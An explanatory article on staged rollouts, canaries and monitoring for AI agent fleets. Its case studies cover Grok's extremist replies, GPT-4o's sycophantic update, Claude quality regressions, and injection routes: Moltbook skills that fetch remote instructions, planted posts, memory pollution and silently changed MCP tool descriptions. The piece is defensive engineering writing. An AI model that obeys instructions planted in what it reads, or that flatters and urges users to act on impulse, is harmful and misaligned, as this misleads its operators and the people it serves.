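- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt limiting the agent to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final response. Together with other prompt changes this damaged its coding, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

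Pinning a model version would not have prevented any of the three changes. The second also contained a latent defect, much like those in the outages, that had no effect until someone returned after a long break. The defect got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning made the bug harder to catch by hiding it in most command-line sessions.

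Because the three changes started on different dates and affected different groups, their combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. A single dated log of changes across all routes would have given the engineers a short list of possible causes, though it would not have shown which were responsible. Anthropic has since made it easier to review and audit changes to the system prompt. It now tests every such change to Claude Code separately on each model, and it promised waiting periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the agent less capable.

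A prompt can also change without anyone meaning to edit it. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers questions publicly on the social network X. On 7 July 2025, an update to software upstream of the bot gave it old instructions that xAI had abandoned, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The instructions included lines encouraging Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. Grok produced antisemitic and other extremist replies, and the update was live for 16 hours.

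The company said that it normally tested both new models and the bot's system prompt before release. Here the model was the same, and the extra text came in through another part of the program. To find this route, an engineer would have had to look at the complete text that reached the model, after all the software had finished assembling it. Looking at the prompt file would not have been enough. (Two months earlier an xAI employee had circumvented the code-review process to modify the bot, so the company had already had one unapproved change of behaviour.)

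The problem then returned through retrieved documents. During the incident Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", which became a widely shared joke. When users asked the newer model Grok 4 for its surname, it had no answer, so it searched the web and found the joke. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted xAI's explanation and showed the repair, a new instruction in the system prompt not to trust outside sources about the model's identity. Removing the old instructions had stopped the original fault, but text resulting from it remained on the web. xAI could not stage or reverse what other people wrote there, so it had to correct the problem through the system prompt, which it did control.

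### Agents that fetch their own instructions

OpenClaw is free software that runs an AI agent continuously on its owner's computer. Owners extend it with *skills*, which are written instructions, often with small programs attached. One popular skill in early 2026 connected agents to Moltbook, a social network where agents post and comment. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, quoted the part of the skill that told each agent to fetch a file from Moltbook's website "and follow it", at intervals of at least four hours. He pointed out that the site's owner, or anyone who broke into the site, could therefore give new instructions to every connected agent. An owner who read the skill and the file carefully before installing the skill would not have seen any later changes to the file.

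In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) studied what happened when such files changed. They collected 1.3 million posts from about 120,000 agents over 40 days and used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to date six changes. By then the standard interval between fetches was 30 minutes. Hard limits, such as a cap on how often an agent could post, changed behaviour at once. Gentle advice to vote for good posts had no visible effect until it became a step in the checklist that agents carried out. After the checklist was redesigned at the start of March, daily posts fell by half.

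This is good evidence that one edited file can shift the behaviour of a very large population of agents, but weaker evidence about the size of each effect. All the agents took the new file at about the same time, so there was no unchanged group for comparison, and some of the fall in March might have had another cause, such as owners losing interest. By skipping the stages, Moltbook lost a way to limit harm and made the effects of a change hard to measure.

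The agents did not belong to one organisation. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, counted about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents. The owners may not have realised it, but their agents formed a single fleet for this purpose, because they took changes from the same source.

How fast a change spreads through such a fleet depends on how often the agents fetch the file. If their fetches are spread evenly over time, the share that has a new file after *t* minutes is *t*/*T*, where *T* is the interval in minutes, until everyone has it. Cloudflare needed about 24 minutes to notice and begin reversing its change of 5 December. In that time, a bad instruction file would reach 80% of agents that check every 30 minutes, but only 10% of those that check every four hours. The longer interval slows the spread of a bad file, but it also delays the corrected one,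 and nobody is comparing the agents that update early with those that update late. If all the agents check on the hour, they all get the bad file at once.

Wiz also found a way to reach the agents without touching the instruction file. Moltbook's database was open to anyone on the internet, and the researchers proved it by editing a live post on the night of 31 January 2026. An attacker could have planted text in posts that thousands of agents were reading. Moltbook secured the database within a few hours of the first report. Agents would have received the planted text as something to read rather than a checklist to carry out, but language models do not reliably distinguish the two.

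An agent may also retain what it reads in the background. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) used a replica of Moltbook to study how this happens in OpenClaw. In the January 2026 version, material from scheduled background checks entered the same memory context that the agent used for its owner's tasks, and the owner might never see that material. Developers later proposed trimming the record of uneventful checks, but the checks and the owner's tasks would still share a memory context. The study concerns the memory of single agents, but if a fleet shares one memory, an entry that one agent picked up this way could reach all the others.

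Some agents add new routes. *VeriGrey* (2026), a paper on a method for testing agents, notes that anyone with a GitHub account can upload a skill to OpenClaw's public collection. The second most downloaded skill there lets an agent find and install further skills by itself. An inventory of such an agent can go out of date without its owner doing anything, unless the owner restricts what it may install.

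### Tools that change under the same name

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside services. A tool's server sends the agent a description of what the tool does and how to use it, and the agent treats that description much like the rest of its instructions. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to these systems, warns that the programs connecting agents to servers did not alert users when a description changed. A server could pass a security review with a harmless description and replace it the next day.

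Such changes are common, and most are probably innocent. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 servers, found that half of those with more than one version had changed what they advertised to agents, two in five silently. Another 370 had moved to a different host while keeping their name.

Version numbers may not reveal that a tool has changed. *ProbeID* (2026) presents a method for checking that a tool is still the one the operator approved. In one test, tools on 16 servers received identical requests over several weeks. From day 22 onwards, seven tools consistently behaved differently from how they had at the start, although every server still reported its original version number. The sample is small, and a changed response is not always harmful. In a separate trial with tools that were deliberately swapped for bad ones, checking behaviour before use cut the share of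 corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%.

Vendors' own update channels carry a different risk, which is that an attacker can use them to distribute malicious code. In July 2025 an attacker exploited a poorly restricted access token to add malicious code to the public source of Amazon Q, a coding assistant that programmers install in their editor. Amazon's release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). No check stopped the code before it reached customers' machines, but a syntax error kept it from running.

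Amazon withdrew that version and issued a clean one, but the malicious code stayed on machines that already had it until their owners updated or removed it. The case also shows why the "who controls it" column of an inventory needs care. Amazon officially controlled this route, but anyone who got hold of the token controlled it too.

### Making the inventory

The retailer could start with one ordinary refund request and record everything that reaches the model while an agent handles it: the assembled prompt, tool descriptions, retrieved pages, memory entries and settings. For each item, an engineer then finds where it is stored, what produces it, and which people and programs can change it. The engineer also has to trace the inputs to whatever produces each item, because the dangerous change at Cloudflare was two steps back from the file that crashed the network.

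After a week in which the retailer has released nothing, the engineer records the same request again and compares the two recordings. Any difference in the inputs came through a route outside the release process. Comparing inputs works better than comparing answers, which vary from run to run anyway. This method misses some changes, such as new weights behind an unchanged model name or an adjustment to the provider's filter. To detect those, the retailer has to repeat a fixed set of test requests many times and look for a shift in the results.

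The next step is to measure how far and how fast each route carries a change. The retailer can add a harmless marker phrase to its returns policy and note when each agent first retrieves it. If the policy is supposed to go to 10 agents first and the phrase turns up in 400, the rollout is not actually staged, as was briefly the case for Azure Front Door. The retailer can also send a few deliberately broken inputs to a test agent kept apart from customers, such as an empty prompt, a tool list twice the usual length, or a policy page with a blank where the refund limit should be. The 2025 outages began with inputs about as simple as these.

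The retailer should deal first with routes that are both fast and open to many writers, such as live web pages and shared memory. It can often do this by giving its agents a reviewed copy instead. It can't slow every route down, because if a manufacturer recalls a dangerous kettle, the retailer will want every agent to stop recommending it within minutes. It can keep a fast route for such cases and restrict what that route carries, for instance to a list of product numbers. A program would check the list's format and length and try it on one agent before the rest. A mistake in the list could take the wrong kettle off sale everywhere, but it would be much less likely to change how the agents handle refunds.

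## Setting the stages of a rollout and the size of the canary

An operator that can release changes gradually still has to decide which units go first, how large each ring is, how long to wait between rings, and what evidence allows the next step or stops the rollout. The right choices depend on the kind of fault, because a schedule that would have caught CrowdStrike's fault within minutes could miss a rare mistake by an AI agent for months.

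### Who goes first

Amazon's cloud business runs in many separate regions around the world. AWS (2021) describes how a typical team there releases new code. The change goes first to a region that handles few requests, where a fault does little harm. It then goes to a busy region, where customers will probably use every part of the new code, then to three regions at once, then to as many as 12, and then to the rest. Each stage begins with "one box", usually a single machine, which handles at most 10% of the requests in its area.

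Updating a lightly used region first limits the damage from faults that appear immediately, but faults that appear only under heavy or varied use may go undetected there. If all the early rings were lightly used, those faults would first appear in the later, larger rings.

*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar order at Microsoft's Azure. A change passes through two test stages and a pilot, then a lightly used region, then a busier one. Azure groups its remaining regions in pairs and updates one region in each pair before the other. A customer who keeps a backup in the paired region therefore has one copy on the old version while Azure updates the other.

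Rings usually grow by a large factor each time. Starting from 0.1% of a fleet, tenfold growth reaches every unit in three more steps, while doubling takes ten. Very large jumps are riskier, though. AWS's *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production* describes how customers can release their own machine-learning models in two steps (the "canary" option) or in as many equal steps as they like (the "linear" option). With two steps, a model goes straight from a small share of the traffic to all of it, so any fault that only occurs with more traffic than the canary received will first appear at full scale.

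Cloudflare chooses its early rings by how much an interruption would matter. Its Workers service, which runs customers' own programs, has separate copies for different groups of customers, and free customers get each change first. Cloudflare updates the least critical groups more often and the most critical more slowly. It expects a bad change to affect only a small percentage of free customers before the system automatically reverses it. But free customers bear this risk for everyone else, and testing on them would miss a fault in a feature that only paying customers use.

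CrowdStrike now lets customers choose whether to be among the first to receive content updates or to take them later, according to The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024). This is fairer than assigning them a place, but every customer has a reason to let somebody else go first. If too many wait, the early group will be small and unlike the rest of the customers. CrowdStrike partly avoids this problem by testing each update internally before releasing it to the early group.

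For AI agents, the operator should also consider what each agent can do. Google's arithmetic for a 5% canary treats every failure as a failed request, and Google notes that it does not cover incidents such as a data leak. Unlike a failed request, which a customer can repeat, a leak of customer data cannot be undone. There is therefore a good case for starting the rollout with agents that cannot take irreversible actions.

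The retailer's first ring might be 10 agents that only draft refunds, with a clerk approving each one. In the next ring, 10 agents could pay refunds themselves, with each agent limited to five refunds a day of up to $50 each. Even if all 10 malfunctioned, they could pay out at most $2,500 a day. Agents that can delete accounts or make large payments would be updated last.

This order can miss payment errors, because an agent that only drafts refunds never uses the payment tool. If a new prompt made agents pay twice whenever the payment system was slow to reply, the drafts would still look correct. A few agents that can make real payments, within strict limits, therefore have to run the new version before the whole fleet does. The retailer should also record each draft before the clerk corrects it, or the corrections will hide the agent's mistakes.

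### How long to wait

A typical AWS team waits at least an hour after each one-box stage, at least 12 hours after the first region, and two to four hours after each later group. A change takes four or five business days to reach every region. The longest wait comes early, when the team knows least about the change. The system also requires a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests to a particular function, because waiting reveals little if almost nobody uses the new code.

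Each wait between stages has to be long enough for a fault to appear, for a person or program to notice it, and for the operator to stop the next stage. The July 2024 fault would have appeared quickly, because the named pipe activity that CrowdStrike identified as the trigger is common on a working computer. If the first ring had contained 0.1% of the 8.5 million machines that crashed, about 8,500 would have failed, most of them probably within minutes.

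That is far more than anyone would have needed to recognise the fault. If one machine in a thousand crashes on an ordinary day, independently of the others, the chance that ten particular machines all crash on a given day is 1 in 10^30, so even ten crashed machines would have been overwhelming evidence.

The wait between stages would have mattered more than the size of the first stage. If CrowdStrike had released the file to 0.1%, 1%, 10% and then 100% of its machines, with 15 minutes between stages, the last stage would have begun after 45 minutes. The company actually took 78 minutes to revert the update, so at that speed the whole fleet would have had the bad file for 33 minutes before the company withdrew it. With two-hour waits, the same response would have limited the damage to the first 0.1% of machines. Fifteen-minute waits would also have worked if the rollout had stopped automatically.

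CrowdStrike's 78-minute response also came when millions of machines were failing. With only 8,500 failures spread over many companies, fewer customers would have complained, and CrowdStrike's staff might have taken longer to react. A crashed machine can't easily report its own crash because its sensor stops sending data, so a check that counts error reports could miss the failure. The rollout has to stop when canary machines stop reporting, as well as when they report problems.

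A rollout needs longer waits between stages to catch slower faults. Li and colleagues found that most catastrophic problems in Azure appear within an hour of a release, but they describe an update to networking software that made machines crash between 24 and 72 hours later. The update script had missed one version of the hardware, which left old firmware running with a new driver. In its guidance, Microsoft suggests a 24-hour wait for most latent bugs, but that wait would have ended just as these crashes began.

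Some AI agents also work on tasks that take days. For systems that process long jobs, Google advises that a canary last at least as long as one job. An agent that traces lost parcels might need two weeks to get from a customer's complaint to a refund. During a three-day canary, many cases would start but only a few would finish, and those would mostly be easy ones.

Frequent releases leave less time for each canary. Google strongly recommends running only one at a time, because overlapping canaries make it hard to tell which change caused a problem. Before the outage, CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 content updates every day, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates*. If it had run one canary at a time, each could have lasted only about two hours. Longer canaries would require bundling updates, which also makes it harder to find the bad one, or letting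 rollouts overlap. Cloudflare lets rollouts overlap for Workers, where it started more than 50 deployments in one week in spring 2026.

### Deciding whether to continue

Google's Canary Analysis Service evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day. The release tool specifies which units have the change, which units without it serve as the control group, and what period to compare. The service needs at least five minutes of data. It runs a statistical test on each measurement, such as the crash rate. It returns a pass or a fail, and a single failed check fails the whole evaluation. Google chose not to include a probability or confidence score because each release tool would then need its own rules for interpreting it.

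Comparing agents on the new version with agents on the old version over the same period helps avoid blaming a good release for outside events. If the retailer's payment provider breaks down, refunds fail in both groups. Comparing the same agents before and after the change would wrongly suggest that the new version caused the failures.

The control group has to match the canary in other ways too. A program that has just restarted may run slowly for a while, so a newly updated canary can look worse than units that have been running for weeks, even if the update is harmless. Google's service therefore accounts for how recently each program restarted and where it runs. The retailer could similarly clear the control agents' memory whenever it clears the canary's.

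Comparing the canary with a matched control group cannot reveal harm that affects both equally, for example when a bad canary slows down a database they share. Google therefore also recommends fixed limits, such as a maximum error rate for the whole service.

Google estimates that the service has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages. It also found that teams without it had noticeably more outages that required a formal review, but this is weaker evidence because teams that adopt such a tool may be more careful anyway. The developers considered ignoring some failed checks as an experiment, but decided that the severity of an outage depends on too many other things for the result to be clear.

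The service also learns what variation is normal for each program, so if engineers keep retrying a dangerous release, the service gradually comes to treat the release's behaviour as normal. In some incidents, engineers disregarded a failed check and released a broken version.

Azure had a further difficulty. More than 300 releases took place there every day, and on a typical day about 45% of its clusters (groups of machines) received more than one. When faults increased, several releases could be responsible. Microsoft adds that some faults are too faint to notice in any single cluster and become clear only when engineers combine data from many. Its Gandalf system pools this data and works as follows:

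1. It sorts error messages into types of fault and predicts how many of each to expect every hour, based on the past 30 days. It marks any count that differs from the prediction by more than four standard deviations.
2. For each unusual fault, it lists the releases that reached the affected machines beforehand. It counts against a release the faults that followed it, and in the release's favour those that were already occurring.
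3. It drops a release from the list unless at least 80% of the machines with the fault had received it.
4. It considers how many machines, clusters and customers the fault affects, and decides whether to stop the release.

The marks in the first step are not enough to stop a release. Azure's management services alone produce more than 2,000 types of fault. Checking 2,000 types every hour would turn up about three counts a day that were more than four standard deviations from the expected value by chance, even if the variation followed a perfect bell curve. The later steps remove most of these false alarms. Gandalf runs a fast analysis of the hour before and after each release, which takes about five minutes, and a fuller analysis of 30 days, which takes about three hours.

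Li and colleagues reported results for two kinds of software in 2018. On the machines that host customers' programs, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures, and 92.4% of its alarms were correct. No bad rollout on these machines caused a major outage. Of the rollouts Gandalf stopped, 99.2% had not yet reached the main production regions.

For Azure's management services, Gandalf assessed more than 1,200 regional rollouts. It raised 39 alarms, of which 2 were false, and missed 2 real faults. *Recall* normally means the share of real faults caught, which here is 37 out of 39, or about 95%. Li and colleagues report a recall of 99.8%, but that looks more like the share of approved rollouts that turned out to be sound. The lower figure is still impressive, though both figures count only the missed faults that somebody eventually noticed.

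An operator can make mistaken overrides of a halt less likely by requiring approval from someone outside the team that wants the release. In one case, Gandalf stopped an update to an Azure service during its canary stage because another service had begun to fail. The team believed from past experience that the failures were unrelated, and the release manager let the update continue. Gandalf stopped it again at the pilot stage, and this time the team investigated and found that the update had caused the failures. The mistake did little harm because another stage remained.

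### How many tasks reveal a rare failure

A check can only detect failures that happen while it is running. If an AI agent fails on a fraction *p* of its tasks, independently each time, the chance of at least one failure in *n* tasks is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Setting this probability to 95% and solving for *n* gives approximately 3/*p*. By the same rule, known as the *rule of three*, an operator that sees no failures in *n* tasks can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

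In a fleet of 100,000 agents that each do 20 tasks a day, a 1% canary has 1,000 agents and does 20,000 tasks a day.

| Failure rate | Tasks for a 95% chance of one failure | Time with a 1% canary | Time with a 10% canary | Failures per day in the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3.6 hours | 22 minutes | 2,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.5 days | 3.6 hours | 200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 15 days | 1.5 days | 20 |
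| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 150 days | 15 days | 2 |

A one-in-a-million failure that would happen twice a day across the whole fleet would take about five months to show up in a 1% canary. These times also assume that the operator notices every failure. A crash is obvious, but a wrong refund with a polite explanation may not be. If the operator's checks catch only one failure in four, detection takes four times as long, and a one-in-10,000 failure takes six days to find.

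A larger canary finds independent failures sooner without causing more of them. If each task fails with probability *p*, the expected number of failures after 3/*p* tasks is three, whether 1,000 agents did those tasks in 150 days or 10,000 did them in 15. The CrowdStrike fault, however, crashed every machine that received it, so each additional machine in the first ring would have meant another crash. The first ring should therefore be as small as possible for a fault that hits every unit, though a tiny ring mainly delays detection when a fault is rare and hits units independently.

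A canary doesn't protect against a failure that would be disastrous even once, because the operator learns of the failure only after it happens. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting a company's only copy of its accounts. The operator has to prevent that by other means, such as denying the agent permission to delete the file.

### Telling a worse agent from an unlucky one

Most agents already make some mistakes, so a single mistake cannot be the signal to stop the rollout. The retailer's refund agents get 1% of requests wrong, and the careless prompt raises this to 3%. Ten canary agents that each handle one request a day will handle 70 in a week. There is about a 12% chance that the careless prompt causes no mistakes in those 70 requests. Even with a good prompt, the chance of at least one mistake is about 50%. The retailer therefore has to compare mistake rates, which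 takes many more requests.

The usual calculation sets two error rates in advance. A *significance level* of 5% means that a harmless change has a 5% chance of looking different from the old version. A *power* of 80% means that a real change of the chosen size has an 80% chance of being detected, so the test misses one in five. With failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of tasks needed in each group is approximately

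*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where 7.85 comes from the chosen significance and power. To tell a failure rate of 1.2% from one of 1%, the operator needs about 42,700 tasks in each group. (Another common approximation gives 42,600.) Because the difference is squared, the number rises steeply as the change gets smaller:

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Tasks needed in each group | Time with 20,000 canary tasks a day |
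|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 765 | about an hour |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 | 9 hours |
| 1% | 1.2% | 42,700 | 2 days |
| 1% | 1.1% | 163,000 | 8 days |

In a fleet that does two million tasks a day, a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 1.2% means 4,000 more failures every day. With its 10 agents, the retailer would need about 11 weeks to confirm even the jump to 3%. A small operator may have to use a much larger canary, or run the new version on a large set of old requests before any customer uses it.

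A larger control group reduces the number of tasks the canary needs, and it is easy to get because the old version is already running everywhere else. With ten times as many control tasks as canary tasks, the canary needs only about 25,000 tasks to distinguish a rate of 1.2% from 1%. Raising the ratio further helps little, and a larger control group is harder to match closely to the canary.

These figures assume that every task is independent, but tasks from the same customer tend to resemble each other. A wholesaler that returns faulty kettles may send the same awkward request 20 times. If each customer sends *m* tasks, and the outcomes of any two tasks from one customer have correlation *ρ*, the required number of tasks is multiplied by

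1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With 20 tasks per customer and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 1.95, so the operator needs about 83,000 tasks instead of 42,700. Running the canary longer can't always make up the difference. If it serves the same 1,000 customers throughout, it can never provide more evidence than 20,000 independent tasks would. Adding customers is therefore more useful than collecting more tasks from the same ones.

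Running many checks also makes false alarms more likely. If an operator compares 12 independent measurements at the 5% level, a harmless change has a 46% chance of failing at least one. Checking the same measurement repeatedly, and stopping the first time it crosses the threshold, also raises the chance of a false alarm. The operator can require stronger evidence from each check or use a *sequential test*, which accounts for repeated looks.

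A rollout for the fleet of 100,000 agents might look like this:

| Agents on the new version | What they can do | Wait | Tasks during the wait | Rarest failure with a 95% chance of appearing | Smallest rise from 1% with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Draft actions for a person to approve | 1 day | 2,000 | 1 in 670 | to 1.8% |
| 1,000 | Act within strict limits | 3 days | 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | to 1.12% |
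| 10,000 | Act with full powers | 7 days | 1.4 million | 1 in 470,000 | to 1.03% |
| 100,000 | Act with full powers | Continued monitoring | 2 million a day | | |

The waits add up to 11 days. The first stage can find only gross faults, but those would do the most damage in a larger stage. Google likewise recommends measuring crashes and failed requests in a small first stage and using subtler measures in later ones. The detection figures again assume independent tasks, so a real fleet would probably do somewhat worse.

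### When the canary does not resemble the fleet

A large canary can still miss a fault if it lacks the units that would show it. If one machine in a thousand has an unusual network card, a random canary of 1,000 machines has a 37% chance of including none. The operator should include a few units of every important kind and choose the rest at random.

Such differences caused many of the faults that Gandalf caught. Engineers had often tested updates with the latest hardware and software, but the machines in use were older or had a different combination. One update failed only when it reached a region in the south of France, late in the rollout, because it did not work with another component there. Gandalf stopped the rollout after the fault had affected three customer subscriptions. Automatic halts are therefore still useful after a change has passed its early stages.

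Customers' choices can also make the early rings unrepresentative. CrowdStrike now offers separate schedules for test machines, ordinary workstations and critical systems, according to its *One Year Later* (2025). If most customers put their critical systems last, the early rings will contain few heavily loaded servers, a weakness shared by the airline's trial on its office laptops.

The retailer would make the equivalent mistake by trying a new prompt only on customers who write in English, or only on those who volunteer for new features. Assigning customers to the two versions at random avoids this. The retailer can also make sure that the canary serves enough customers from small but important groups, such as those reporting a dangerous product.

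The canary also has to run at representative times. Azure's customers create more virtual machines on weekdays, so failures of those requests rise during the week and fall at weekends. A control group prevents the operator from blaming a release for the Monday rise. But if the canary ends on Friday, neither group has run under weekend conditions, so the comparison provides no evidence of how the release behaves then. A full week is a sensible minimum for an important change.

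AWS teams usually avoid starting releases at night or on weekends, and many also avoid Fridays, because engineers take longer to respond at those times. An operator can still test for a full week by starting on a Tuesday and letting the canary run through the weekend.

Seasonal patterns are harder to test because a team can't wait a year to approve a prompt. A retailer that changes its agents in October won't see returns of Christmas presents until January. It can test the new version on last January's requests, but it should also keep a control group on the old version when the season begins so that it can compare the two.

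### The case for speed

While an update is limited to an early ring, most of the fleet goes without it, which matters most in security. In the hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2024), Meyers compared CrowdStrike's customers to a population with community immunity, because when the company stops an attack on one customer, it gains a new defence for all the others. Staging delays that defence for most customers. It can also help attackers, who may be able to work out a weakness from the first copies of a fix and then attack machines that have not yet received it.

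Meyers testified that CrowdStrike had worked for a decade without another incident like the one in July. At 11 updates a day, it would have sent about 40,000 in that time, one of which crashed 8.5 million machines. That is a rough average of 210 crashed machines per update. If staging delays each update by four hours, it protects more machines than it exposes as long as attackers use the delay to break into an average of fewer than 210 machines per update that it would have protected.

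This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. CrowdStrike probably sent fewer updates in its early years, which would raise the average. A break-in can also be much worse than a crash, which makes delay more harmful. Still, the comparison suggests releasing some updates faster than others. An update that blocks an attack already spreading through hundreds of companies could justify the risk of a fast rollout, while a routine one like the July 2024 update could wait.

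Even an urgent update can go through short stages. Three 15-minute waits add only 45 minutes, and with an automatic halt they would have been enough to catch the July fault. They would not be long enough to catch a fault that takes a day to appear, so the operator has to keep monitoring after the release is complete.

AWS puts urgent changes through all the usual stages, but with shorter waits. To compensate, the most senior engineers review the change and its urgency, the team holds back other changes, and people watch the release as it happens. In early 2018, Azure was protecting millions of machines against Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws in computer processors. Its engineers set Gandalf to miss as few problems as possible and accepted more false alarms, because they had enough people to investigate every one.

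An emergency route needs its own checks because it carries changes people make in a hurry, as in Cloudflare's outage of December 2025. The operator also has to limit which changes qualify, or routine updates will take the fastest route too, as CrowdStrike's did before July 2024.

The operator of the 100,000 agents might need an emergency filter when a trick for obtaining refunds spreads online. In 15 minutes, a 1% canary handles about 208 tasks. If the filter wrongly blocks one request in five, the operator will almost certainly find out. If it blocks one legitimate request in 1,000, the operator has only about a 19% chance of seeing even one such error. The operator could therefore release the filter after 15 minutes but set it to expire in a week unless it has passed the ordinary stages by then.

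## Choosing measures that show an AI agent has changed for the worse

An operator can stop a faulty rollout only if someone notices the failure. Unlike a crashed computer, an AI agent that gets worse at its job because of an update usually still replies on time, in fluent sentences and without an error code. The error rates and response times that most monitoring systems record therefore look normal.

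*AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced model update, it occasionally ignores the instruction. Satisfaction scores begin to dip, but nobody identifies the pattern for weeks. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which classifies failures in monitoring AI systems, estimates that such silent changes take between a day and several weeks to detect.

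### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the model flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

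OpenAI had put the update through four kinds of review:

- *Offline evaluations* ran the model on fixed sets of questions covering maths, coding, chat and personality.
- Safety evaluations looked mostly for direct harm that a malicious user could do with the model.
- Expert staff spent time talking to the model to see whether it behaved as intended.
- An *A/B test*, in effect a canary, gave the new version to a small number of users. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers, and how they used the product.

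The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it and its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' vague unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

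The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

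OpenAI had therefore trained the model partly to win approval and then tested it by measuring approval. Flattery improved the test results, so a larger canary or longer bake time with the same measures would only have made the company more confident in a bad model. Unlike CrowdStrike, which released its content without a staged trial, OpenAI did run one, but the results were misleading.

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. That is fair with hindsight, but experienced testers probably have some doubts about most releases, and a company that stopped for every doubt would release very little. It is better to test the doubt. In perhaps a day, OpenAI could have had the old and new versions of the model answer a few hundred messages from people describing bad plans,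 and counted how often each version encouraged them.

The company promised several changes:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was indirect and the A/B results were good.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, and improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
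- It would sometimes add an "alpha" phase for users who volunteer to give direct feedback.
- It would announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.
- It would revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Letting qualitative evidence block a launch most directly addresses what went wrong. The alpha phase protects users less well, because people who volunteer to try a new model early may differ from those whom flattery harms most.

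### Weeks of worse answers from Claude

In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models degraded some of the models' answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes a routing error that affected 16% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, in the worst hour on 31 August. A misconfiguration on some servers caused errors in the generated text. A latent bug in the compiler that translates the model's program for the chips affected the smaller Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one of the Sonnet 4 problems from 5 August to 4 September.

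The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic's internal checks missed the faults and that its engineers could identify them only after many users had complained. One reason, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic*, a commentary on the company's postmortem, is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If an agent writes a broken line of code, sees the error message and corrects it, it still passes a test that checks only the final result, even though the user saw the mistake and waited longer. An evaluation that also counted corrected errors and extra steps might have shown the decline.

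Privacy rules slowed the investigation too. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations that users have not reported, so the engineers often could not see the answers people were complaining about. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different types of hardware, and the complaints did not point to any single cause.

The trouble with Claude Code in spring 2026 followed a similar course. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its own staff's use reproduced the problems. Each of the three changes had escaped notice in its own way:

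- In internal tests, the lower reasoning effort made the agent slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic measured this loss correctly but misjudged how much users would mind it.
- The bug that deleted old reasoning appeared only after a long break, which helps explain why the company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.
- The prompt that limited the agent's wording passed several weeks of testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation then showed a 3% drop.

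A drop of that size is easy to miss. If it means a fall from 70% to 67% of tasks completed, an operator would need about 3,800 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Anthropic said it was able to find and fix all three problems because users sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. It also promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version instead of a build for testing new features.

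### Rerunning fixed tasks

The quickest check is to give the old and new versions the same tasks and compare the results, which can take minutes and exposes no customers to the new version. But an overall score can hide tasks that the new version breaks. *AgentDevel* (2026), a method for releasing improved versions of agents, counts the tasks that flip from pass to fail separately from those that flip from fail to pass. If a new version fixes 40 of 1,000 tasks and breaks 30, its score rises by one percentage point, but the retailer should not release it if all 30 broken tasks are claims for lost parcels.

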